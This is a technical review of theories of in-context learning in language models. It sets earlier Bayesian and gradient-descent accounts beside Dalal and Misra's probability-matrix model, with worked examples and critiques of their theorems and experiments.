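# Vishal Misra's Bayesian model of language models and earlier Bayesian accounts of in-context learning

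## Earlier explanations of in-context learning, 2021 to 2023

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a new task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the ability widely known in 2020. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with translation from French to English. Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", the model continues with "dog", so two word pairs are enough to specify the task.

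Since 2021 researchers have explained in-context learning in two main ways. Some argue that the network's output amounts to Bayesian inference about which task the examples in the prompt came from. Others argue that the network runs a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, on the examples as it processes them. Vishal Misra and Siddhartha Dalal of Columbia University published their Bayesian model in 2024, after both explanations had appeared, so how new it is depends on what the earlier papers had established.

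*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Suppose the latent task, the hidden rule behind the examples, is either to give each person's nationality or to give their occupation. The prior is the probability of each rule before any evidence, say 0.2 for nationality and 0.8 for occupation. Suppose also that a nationality follows "was" 90% of the time under the nationality rule and 10% of the time under the occupation rule.

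Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to one. After the Einstein line, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the nationality rule has a posterior (updated probability) of 0.69. After the Gandhi line, its posterior is 0.95. The posterior predictive is the forecast of the next item, averaged over the hypotheses with their posteriors as weights. The probability that a nationality comes next is therefore 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.86, up from 0.26 before the two examples.

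### Inferring a latent concept

Xie and colleagues proposed that training on text with long-range coherence could make a next-token predictor learn in context without anyone intending it. In their model, each document starts with a "concept" drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process whose unseen state moves by fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step. These symbols make up the document. A biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the opening tokens.

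A prompt comes from a different procedure. Pick one concept, generate several short examples from it independently, put a delimiter such as a line break between them, and add an unfinished example at the end. If the language model has fitted its training text perfectly, its output is the posterior predictive

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}),$$

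which is the Marie Curie calculation with an integral in place of a two-term sum. If the posterior piles up on the right concept as examples accumulate, the model does the task.

The difficulty is that prompts look nothing like training documents. In a biography "German" leads to an occupation and almost never to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the correct concept. Textbook theorems on how posteriors concentrate usually assume that the data came from the model, and here they did not. Xie and colleagues get round this by comparing concepts with one another. Write $\theta^*$ for the concept behind the prompt and $\theta$ for a rival. With $n$ examples, the rival enters the integral with a weight of $\exp(n\,r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the log of the ratio between the prompt's probability under $\theta$ and under $\theta^*$, divided by $n$. If $r_n$ settles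 at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. This happens when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side adds up, over the $k$ tokens of one example, how far the rival's predictions lie from the prompt's distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The right side bounds the error introduced by each example's unnatural start and by the delimiter. Longer examples increase the left side without changing the right side. When every rival meets the condition, the error rate tends to the lowest achievable one as the number of examples grows. Rivals too close to rule out make similar predictions, and under some further assumptions the excess error from them falls roughly as $1/k$.

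To try this out, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC: 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that carries a running summary from token to token. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, the percentages correct were:

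| Network | Parameters | 50-symbol vocabulary | 100-symbol vocabulary | 150-symbol vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2 | 67.4 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7 | 88.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8 | 95.8 | 99.2 |

The LSTM outperformed the Transformers every time, although it had the fewest parameters. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because an LSTM resembles a hidden Markov model. That seems right, and it fits their theory, which is entirely about the distribution of the text and doesn't involve Transformers. They also report that larger Transformers did better at in-context learning at the same training loss. The evidence for that is thin, because the margins of error for 12 and 16 layers overlap on the 50-symbol vocabulary and the gain disappears on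 the 150-symbol one.

In their ablations, in-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept. It also failed when the transitions were random, even though the training text then included every possible pair of neighbouring symbols, and on prompts from five new concepts. A Bayesian would expect this last failure, because no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior probability is zero. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, similar to the effect in GPT-3. All these scores measure accuracy on the most likely next token, which is a looser test than comparing the network's probabilities with the exact posterior predictive.

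*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts, such as those given to GPT-3. It assumes that the prompt's concept is in the training family and that the text comes from hidden Markov models. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), follow-up work that year loosened these assumptions. One group proved that in-context learning must appear when the training text is a mixture of the later tasks, and another extended the idea to the joint distribution of languages more broadly.

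### Running a learning algorithm

Xie and colleagues describe what a well-trained predictor should output, but not how a network computes it. Garg and colleagues instead started with a task simple enough that the candidate algorithms are in statistics textbooks. For each prompt, they drew a new random weight vector $w$ in 20 dimensions and random inputs $x_i$, then computed $y_i = w\cdot x_i$. They trained a 9.5-million-parameter Transformer to predict each $y$ from the pairs before it.

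Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, needs 20 examples to solve this problem exactly. The Transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1. The network could not have done this by recalling weight vectors from training. Training included 32 million of them, but using even the best one would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, the error from using the best one would have been about 0.5, but the network still did about as well as before.

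The 10,000-vector result is hard to reconcile with a literal Bayesian reading. An ideal reasoner whose prior covered exactly those vectors would more or less have to choose the best-fitting one, but the Transformer behaved as if its prior covered all linear functions. Models trained on five concepts in GINC did not generalise to a sixth, while training on 10,000 vectors led to generalisation across the whole space, so the variety of training tasks probably matters a good deal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists it among the factors that determine whether a model memorises or generalises in context.

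Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, asked which algorithm such a network runs. They first proved that a Transformer can implement at least two. One is gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The other is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on large weights. They then trained networks on eight-dimensional problems and compared the networks' predictions with those of several algorithms. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks of two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and networks of eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares. Akyürek and colleagues could also decode the least-squares weight vector from the network's internal activations,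 most clearly around layer 12 of 16. The decoding needed a nonlinear probe, so the network was not storing the vector in the same way as the construction in their proof.

The cleanest construction is by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Take a linear model $y = Wx$ with starting weights $W_0$ and the squared-error loss $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2$ over $N$ examples. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

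$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top},$$

and so changes the prediction for a test input by $\Delta W x_{\text{test}}$. Now take one layer of attention, the operation by which a Transformer mixes information from other tokens into the current one. Each token supplies a key and a value, the current token supplies a query, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. (Standard attention also passes the matches through a softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues leave it out, hence "linear" attention.) Let each token hold a pair $(x_i,y_i)$. Choose weight matrices that make the key $x_i$, the query $x_{\text{test}}$ and the value $W_0x_i-y_i$, and scale the output by $\eta/N$. The layer then adds

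$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{test}})=-\Delta W x_{\text{test}}$$

to the slot where the test answer goes, and a final change of sign gives the prediction after one gradient step.

This is easy to check by hand when $W_0=0$. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the test input is 3. The layer returns $-\frac{\eta}{2}(2\cdot 3+4\cdot 6)=-15\eta$, and changing the sign gives a prediction of $15\eta$. A learning rate of 0.4 gives 6, the right answer for $y=2x$, and a learning rate of 0.2 gives 3.

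The paper was influential because it showed that training finds this solution by itself. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss the same. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was looser with softmax attention. The researchers limit their findings to small Transformers and simple regression problems.

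### Where the accounts agree, and what a point estimate leaves out

For linear regression the two accounts can both be true. Suppose the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and each $y_i$ carries Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2.$$

Multiplying this expression by $-2\sigma^2$ gives the ridge regression loss with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and the Bayesian mean prediction equals the ridge prediction. Gradient descent on the ridge loss converges to the same prediction. Akyürek and colleagues tested the correspondence by varying the noise and the prior. For every ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ they tried, the ridge penalty that best described the trained network was the Bayesian one.

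For the two examples above, with both variances equal to 1, ridge regression gives a weight of 10/6, or 1.67, and a prediction of 5 at the test input. A single gradient step from zero reaches the same weight if the learning rate is one third. In higher dimensions, one plain step usually cannot match ridge regression, because each direction needs its own step size. The review *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best a one-layer linear Transformer can do is a single "preconditioned" step, which adjusts the step size for each direction.

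The Bayesian posterior also gives the next $y$ a variance of 2.5 around that 5, or a standard deviation of about 1.6. Ridge regression and gradient descent return only the 5, which could be based on two examples or a thousand. The regression experiments cannot show whether a network tracks this uncertainty, because squared-error training rewards predicting the mean and the network outputs one number. Agreement with ridge regression is therefore good evidence that a network computes the posterior mean, but hardly any evidence that it represents the rest of the posterior. Language models do output a full set of probabilities, and the later tests by Misra and his co-authors measure the uncertainty itself.

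### The dispute over pretrained models

The regression results all come from networks trained on regression. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder claim that ordinary pretrained GPT models do "implicit finetuning" when they process examples. Their algebra also drops the softmax, which lets them split attention into a part that depends on the query text and a part that depends on the examples. The second part has the form of a matrix added to the weights. A gradient update to a linear layer has the same form, but so do many updates that don't lower any sensible loss, so the evidence for the claim has to come from the experiments.

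Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification datasets. Of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected, in-context learning also got an average of 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. Some of that overlap follows from accuracy alone. On the SST2 film-review data, the smaller model using in-context learning got 92.7% of all cases right and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning got only 73.9% of all cases right on the same data, a large gap for two procedures that are said to be the same. Dai and colleagues also found that both procedures changed the attention outputs in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, compared with roughly zero for random changes.

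Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found problems with that similarity score in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. Because of a normalisation step, two unrelated random changes can score 0.25. Without that step, an untrained Transformer, which cannot learn in context, scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets. The trained model still scored higher on three of the five in a second measure, based on attention patterns, so the result is less one-sided than the paper's abstract suggests. Deutch and colleagues also object that a layer's output in a forward pass depends only on the layers before it, whereas its gradient in fine-tuning depends on the layers after it. A version of gradient descent that follows the forward-pass order matched in-context learning more closely, but its similarity scores were still low.

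In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguished two claims that earlier work had conflated. The first is that some weights make a Transformer perform gradient descent, and the second is that training on natural text produces such weights. They accept that the constructions prove the first claim but argue that there is little evidence for the second. Von Oswald's construction would need over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices of Meta's language model LLaMa-7B to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. Shen and colleagues also object that nobody has shown how training could reach such weights. This is true of training on natural text, but von Oswald did reach them by training on regression tasks.

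Their behavioural tests carry more weight than the sparsity count, since a network could implement the same algorithm with differently arranged matrices.

In-context learning is known to depend on the order of examples, while full-batch gradient descent ignores it. On LLaMa-7B, in-context learning was also clearly more sensitive to order than two variants of gradient descent that process examples in sequence or in small batches. Shen and colleagues then gave the model the same examples, between one and eight of them, as a prompt and as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The predictions from two prompts with the examples in different orders were closer to each other than to the fine-tuned model's predictions. The model also learned more slowly from fine-tuning than from prompts. Its fine-tuned accuracy on the AGNews topic data rose from 42% with eight examples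 to 69% with 512.

This is strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning is fine-tuning of the whole model, but weaker evidence against the idea that it is gradient descent on a small model inside the network. Shen and colleagues could test only a few guesses about where that small model might be, and they say an exhaustive search was not feasible.

Later work at Google Research took a different approach to the weight-update idea. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that a context has the same effect on a Transformer block as a small change to the weights of the layer after attention. Let $a$ be the attention output without the context, $\delta$ what the context adds to it, and $W$ the next layer's weights. The change $\Delta W = W\delta\,a^{\top}/\|a\|^2$ gives $(W+\Delta W)a = W(a+\delta)$, so the altered layer produces the same output without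 the context as the original layer does with it. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to the designs of current models and reproduced the outputs of Google's Gemma 3 almost exactly.

This is a limited reply to Shen and colleagues, because the identity holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, and the change has to be computed afresh for every token. Dherin and colleagues themselves note that any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The debate remained open in 2025 and 2026. Goldwaser and colleagues call the mechanism a central research question with several complementary theories, and *From Approximation to Emergence* also describes several coexisting interpretations.

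## The probability matrix of Dalal and Misra, 2024

In *The Matrix*, Dalal and Misra (2024) treat the network as a black box and model only how its next-token probabilities depend on the prompt. They set aside the question of what happens inside its layers, which is the subject of the dispute over gradient descent.

Misra came to the subject through cricket. He had co-founded the website Cricinfo in the 1990s, and its owner, ESPN, ran a huge statistics database that few fans used because the search form was daunting. In 2020 Misra got early access to GPT-3 and tried to use it to let people search the database in English. He recalls in The a16z Show's *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), a podcast interview, that he invented a small query language and collected about 1,500 English questions with their translations into it. For each new question, a search picked out the most similar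 old ones to put in the prompt. GPT-3 then answered in the query language, which could not have been in its training data. According to Columbia Engineering's *Vishal Misra Develops Revolutionary Search Tool for Data-Hungry ESPN Cricket Fans*, Misra found that GPT-3 alone solved 5% of the problem, and he needed other parsing and language-modelling techniques for the rest. But he could not explain why GPT-3's part worked, so he started building a mathematical model.

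Dalal and Misra posted the first version of their paper on 5 February 2024 and the second on 24 September. The second, retitled *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024), keeps most of the theory and adds the cricket example, experiments with Meta's Llama-3 and a discussion of related work.

### A row for every prompt

The probability matrix is a table with a column for each token in the vocabulary and a row for each possible prompt. Each row lists the probabilities of the next token after that prompt. In the row for "Protein", nearly every entry is close to zero, but "synthesis" and "shake" have sizeable probabilities. Words about exercise are likely in the row for "Protein shake", and words about biology are likely in the row for "Protein synthesis". For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table has 50,000 columns and $50{,}000^{8000}$ rows, a number with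 37,592 digits.

Most of those rows are for gibberish, but even the rest would be far too many to store. Dalal and Misra therefore describe a language model as a compressed approximation of the table. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so an ideal model would reproduce every row. A real model is trained on only a sample of the world's text and must fit what it learns into a limited number of parameters. It also works with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, rather than the text itself.

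In the Bayesian part of the paper's account, the model processes a prompt in two steps. First, it finds the stored embeddings closest to the prompt's embedding and uses their next-token probabilities as the prior. Second, it treats the prompt as new evidence and updates the prior to get the posterior, from which it draws the next token. If the prompt is already familiar from training, the posterior equals the prior.

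Dalal and Misra use Bayes' rule loosely. They don't specify a likelihood (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis) for ordinary prompts, and without one the rule gives no numbers. They also use the prompt first to select the prior and then to update it, which looks like counting the same evidence twice. Their account becomes exact only in a much simpler case.

### Adding counts and multiplying odds

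The simpler case is a label swap. In a prompt about the sentiment of reviews, for instance, "foo" might replace "positive". Dalal and Misra reduce this to one label, A, that the prompt replaces with another, B. They give the probability of each label a Beta prior, whose two parameters act like counts of earlier observations: $\alpha$ for A and $\beta$ for B. After $n$ examples that all have the new label, the probability that the next label is B is

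$$P(\text{B}\mid n)=\frac{\beta+n}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.01$, A is 30 times as likely as B under the prior. One example raises the probability of B from 0.032 to 0.771, and three raise it to 0.909. If both parameters are ten times as large, B starts at the same probability, but three examples raise it only to 0.508. The speed of learning therefore depends on the sum $\alpha+\beta$, which Dalal and Misra call the prior sample size. After $n$ examples, the probability of the old label, A, is its starting value multiplied by $1/(1+n/(\alpha+\beta))$. The sum is therefore also the number of examples needed to halve that probability, about a third of an example in the first case and three in the second.

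Inference between fixed hypotheses, the kind Xie and colleagues proposed, gives a different learning curve. As an illustration (the numbers come from neither paper), suppose one rule produces label A 95% of the time and label B otherwise, and a second rule does the reverse. An example with label B is 19 times as probable under the second rule as under the first. In the table, the second rule starts at the same probability, 0.032.

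| Examples seen | Label B, Beta prior 0.3 and 0.01 | Label B, Beta prior 3 and 0.1 | Posterior of the B rule, two fixed rules | Label B, two fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.268 | 0.386 | 0.397 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.412 | 0.923 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.909 | 0.508 | 0.996 | 0.946 |

Each example multiplies the odds between the fixed rules by 19, whereas in the Beta model it adds one to a count. After ten examples, the Beta model with the first prior still gives the old label a probability of 0.029, while the posterior probability of the old fixed rule has fallen to about five in a trillion. However, the fixed rules can never give label B a probability above 0.95, whereas the Beta model's probability keeps rising towards 1.

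An experimenter could tell the two apart. Suppose the fixed-rule model is correct, and someone fits a Beta prior to the first two probabilities in the last column, 0.079 and 0.397. It predicts 0.55 after the second example, but the true figure is 0.88.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared curves of both types on small Transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues. They compared their own formula, which multiplies odds, with three others. One was a "bounded power law", $C(1+n/n_c)^{-a}+K$, which has the same form as Dalal and Misra's ratio when $a=1$ and $K=0$. When fitted to the whole curve, all four formulas did about equally well, with normalised errors between 0.0268 and 0.0279. When fitted to the first 5% of the curve and used to predict the rest, the odds-multiplying formula had the lowest error,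 0.049, and the bounded power law the highest, 0.114. But the test favours a fixed-hypothesis formula, because GINC text is generated by five fixed hidden Markov models, and the bounded power law's exponent was free rather than fixed at 1 as in Dalal and Misra's ratio. The more useful lesson is probably that a good fit to a whole learning curve is little evidence for one formula over another.

### Do larger models have smaller prior counts?

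Dalal and Misra also use the sum $\alpha+\beta$ to explain why larger models adapt to swapped labels better than smaller ones, a result Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2023. They argue that a larger model spreads its probability across many more labels and parameters, so $\alpha+\beta$ is smaller for any two labels and the model learns faster.

Neither version of the paper measures $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in any model, and the values in the label-swap example are illustrative. Both versions are also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Right after saying that larger models learn better, they say that Bayesian learning "mimics this behavior by increasing" the sum, but their own calculation shows that a larger sum would slow learning. The later sentence about smaller sums is presumably the intended claim. Even so, that claim fits awkwardly with the idea of a prior sample size, because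 if the parameters stand for past observations, a model trained on more text should have larger counts.

The claim would be fairly easy to test. A single probability is not enough, because, as *BayesBench* (2026) points out for coin flips, it gives only the mean of the posterior. Beta priors with parameters 1 and 1 or 100 and 100 both put the chance of heads at 0.5. But if the prior really is a Beta, the probabilities of B before and after one example, $p_0$ and $p_1$, are enough to find the sum:

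$$\alpha+\beta=\frac{1-p_1}{p_1-p_0}.$$

For 0.032 and 0.771 this gives 0.31, as it should. Every probability after the first example is then a testable prediction.

The closest evidence, from coin-flip experiments, is mixed. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Size did not substantially change the models' priors, and the largest model was mostly worse than the smaller ones at using the flips in the prompt. *BayesBench* found that larger models' predictions differed more clearly between coins with different biases. Neither study estimated $\alpha+\beta$ for swapped labels, so the explanation is still a conjecture, and the Pythia results are evidence against a simple version of it.

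### The Dirichlet theorem

A Beta prior makes the algebra easy, but a network's implicit prior need not have that shape. Dalal and Misra address this with a theorem about Dirichlet distributions, which extend the Beta to more than two outcomes. A finite mixture of Dirichlet distributions can approximate any prior over next-token probabilities that has a continuous and bounded density.

The proof uses a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, with one component for every possible set of counts $x_1,\dots,x_m$ when $n$ tokens are drawn from an unknown distribution. Each component has parameters $x_i+1$ and is weighted by the height of the prior at the frequencies $x_i/n$. With two outcomes and $n=2$, the components are Beta(1, 3), Beta(2, 2) and Beta(3, 1), weighted by the height of the prior at 0, ½ and 1. As $n$ grows, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities and the mixture approaches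 the prior. Updating the mixture is simple because each component's parameters increase by the new counts, and the components that predicted the data better gain weight.

*Beyond the Black Box* describes this as a multi-dimensional generalisation of a result Dalal and W. J. Hall published in 1983. The first version proves the same theorem but cites the 1983 paper only for its discussion of prior sample sizes.

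The theorem is mathematically sound, but the construction is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 1.25 billion components even for $n=2$. A more serious problem is that Dalal and Misra say their label-swap result holds for any prior because mixtures of Betas can approximate any prior, which doesn't follow. Learning is much slower with prior parameters 3 and 0.1 than with 0.3 and 0.01. A mixture of two very narrow Betas, one near 0.05 and the other near 0.95, behaves almost exactly like the two fixed rules, with odds that multiply. The general model therefore fits every curve in the table above, so it doesn't predict any particular one.

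### The continuity theorem

The other theorem concerns $T$, the map from a prompt's embedding to its next-token probabilities. Dalal and Misra assume that mixing two embeddings mixes the outputs in the same proportion:

$$T(\lambda e_1+(1-\lambda)e_2)=\lambda T(e_1)+(1-\lambda)T(e_2),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

Since probabilities are bounded, Dalal and Misra conclude that $T$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the embedding makes only a small change in the output. They use the theorem to justify approximating the row for an unfamiliar prompt by a weighted average of the rows for familiar prompts.

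The assumption is false for actual language models, because they turn scores called logits into probabilities with a softmax, which is not linear. Suppose there are two tokens and the first one's logit is fixed at 0. If the second has a logit of 0, its probability is 0.5, and if it has a logit of 4, its probability is 0.982. The average of the two probabilities is 0.741, but a logit of 2, halfway between 0 and 4, gives a probability of 0.881. This argument is this report's own analysis, not a published criticism.

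The assumption also causes a problem unrelated to the softmax. Dalal and Misra's example of an embedding space is the whole of $\mathbb{R}^r$, which extends without limit in every direction. Suppose that one step in some direction raises a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the assumption, each further step of the same length must add another 0.1, so the probability would be 1.1 after six steps in total. Since no probability can exceed 1, the only maps on the whole space that meet the theorem's conditions are constant ones, which ignore the prompt. Restricting the embeddings to a bounded region would fix this problem, but not the mismatch with the softmax.

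To defend the assumption, Dalal and Misra suggest thinking of a mixed embedding as a random choice between the two embeddings, with probability $\lambda$ of picking the first. The average output of such a choice is the weighted average of the two outputs. But the network receives one blended embedding, so this doesn't show that its output is the weighted average.

The operations inside a Transformer are continuous, so continuity still holds, but Dalal and Misra can no longer justify averaging the rows of the matrix.

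### Watching Llama-3 learn the query language

For the cricket queries, *Beyond the Black Box* proposes a procedure for building an answer. The procedure finds the example question that is most probable given the new one and sets aside the parts they share. It repeats this with whatever is left until every part has a match, then assembles the answer from the corresponding pieces of the example answers. This works only if every part of the new question has a counterpart in the examples.

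Dalal and Misra then displayed Llama-3's next-token probabilities as colours, from red for low to green for high. In a prompt with four cricket questions and their translations, the first translation was mostly orange and red. By the third, the model gave high probabilities to the query language, and when it translated the final question, almost the only uncertainty was whether to put a space after a comma.

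That final question was about the "highest losing team total", and one of the examples was about the biggest total "in defeat". When Dalal and Misra replaced that example with an irrelevant one, Llama-3 produced a query about teams that had lost the toss instead of the match. It also copied a reversed sort order from an example about the lowest total, a second mistake that they don't discuss. They had predicted a failure of this kind, but almost any theory would have, since none of the remaining examples showed how to express losing a match in the query language.

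Dalal and Misra also tested ordinary text. They edited a news story about falling markets to name Ramesh K Sitaraman as chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Llama-3 gave that name a high probability at the next mention of the chairman. They take this as evidence that Bayesian learning happens with all prompts, not only lists of examples.

Dalal and Misra did not compute a posterior to compare with the probabilities in these displays. The paper includes a formula that could give one for the cricket queries, but it needs Dirichlet parameters that they never estimated. Growing confidence is consistent with Bayesian inference, but gradient descent or simply copying earlier patterns would also produce it. Columbia University's public tool *TokenProbe* shows the same kind of display and includes a sample task that turns questions about films into structured queries.

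### Why the matrix needs further assumptions

The matrix has the same weakness to a greater degree, because every next-token predictor has such a matrix. A program that ignored its prompt would have one with identical rows. A program that became less likely to use label B each time it saw an example of B would also have one. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of a whole text, and conditioning on the text's opening gives the entries back. In this sense, any next-token predictor obeys Bayes' rule, whatever it has learned.

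A Bayesian model is testable only if it restricts how the rows relate to one another. The Beta calculation does this by treating the labels in a prompt as repeated draws with a single unknown probability, so only the number of each label matters, not the order. The matrix makes no such assumption, since each longer prompt has its own row. The assumption may not hold for real models, because the order of examples is known to affect them. Another possible restriction is the martingale property, under which a forecast should not drift on average when the model is fed its own predictions. Researchers later tested pretrained models for this property.

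The first version based one prediction on the size of the table. Extending the prompt from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 increases the number of rows from $50{,}000^{8000}$ to $50{,}000^{128000}$, and Dalal and Misra thought models with the same basic design were unlikely to be as accurate over the longer length. But the number of rows is a poor measure of difficulty. Even four-token prompts have about $6\times10^{18}$ possible rows, far more than any network has parameters, and models can still handle them because the rows share so much structure. The second version drops this section, though it still lists the fading of earlier text in long prompts as a limitation of language models.

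The first version also doesn't cite Xie and colleagues, who had published their Bayesian account more than two years before. The second version cites them but says that they "focus specifically on in-context learning", while Dalal and Misra provide a broader framework for the behaviour of language models. Dalal and Misra do cover more topics, including hallucination and chain-of-thought prompting, where a model works through a problem in steps. Still, Xie and colleagues' theory also starts from ordinary documents, and it makes definite assumptions about how they arise. The matrix applies more widely largely because it assumes so little, which is also why it yields fewer predictions.

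One early forum reader called the paper the most interesting thing they had seen on how Transformers work, but admitted that they could not follow the mathematics. Others objected that almost anything could count as Bayesian. In a forum thread about Misra's later article, *Attention is Bayesian Inference*, a self-described machine-learning researcher argued that every learning algorithm has both a Bayesian and a frequentist interpretation. Another user asked which theorem this was and got only an example from linear regression. The objection is fair for the matrix but too strong for the Beta model, which rules out most learning curves.

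On The a16z Show, Misra attributed some of the hostility to the old rivalry between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians, but he conceded that the critics might have a point. He said that the first paper's evidence was empirical, and that to convince them he would need a task whose exact posterior he could calculate and compare with a network's output.

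## Small networks checked against exact Bayesian answers, 2025 and 2026

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, December 2025) describes "Bayesian wind tunnels", synthetic tasks for which researchers can calculate the exact posterior and compare it with a network's forecasts at every position. The main measure is the entropy error, which is the average gap between the network's entropy and the exact entropy. Entropy is the uncertainty of a forecast in bits, and it equals $\log_2 m$ for $m$ equally likely outcomes.

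In the bijection task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for the next input. No output can belong to two inputs, so after 17 pairs three outputs remain, each with probability 1/3. The exact entropy is then $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, down from 4.32 at the start. A Transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new matchings. It could not have memorised them, because there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible matchings.

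However, the exact answer follows a simple rule that gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. A network can apply it by keeping a list of used outputs, without representing whole matchings as hypotheses.

The other main task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five visible symbols. Each sequence has its own model, and its first ten tokens encode the model's probabilities. The network has to keep track of the hidden state. In a smaller example with two states, A and B, each state persists with probability 0.8. A emits the symbol x 90% of the time and B 30%. If the probability of A is 0.6 now, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 one step later. If the next symbol is x, Bayes' rule raises this probability to 0.504/(0.504 + 0.132), or about 0.79. The exact calculation repeats these two operations at every step.

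A Transformer with 2.68 million parameters, trained on sequences of 20 steps, had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, 0.0125 over 30 and 0.029 over 50. A next-token predictor's first 20 forecasts cannot depend on later symbols, so their error is the same in a longer sequence. Steps 21 to 30 must therefore have an average error of about 0.037, some 500 times that of the first 20, and steps 31 to 50 an average of 0.053. These figures suggest that the error climbs steeply just past the training length and more slowly afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues instead report that it grows smoothly, with no jump after step 20, and call this strong evidence of an algorithm that works at any position. The error stays small, so much of what the network learned does carry over to longer sequences, but probably not as an exact algorithm.

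A network could match the correct entropy of 1.585 bits and still be wrong, for example by spreading its probability evenly over three outputs already used. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence from the exact distribution, which was 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the bijection task and 0.00011 in the Markov task (a nat is 1.44 bits). For the Markov task they also report a total variation distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, of 0.018. The two Markov figures can't both be right, since by Pinsker's inequality that distance requires a divergence of at least 0.00065 nats, but the gap is small by either figure.

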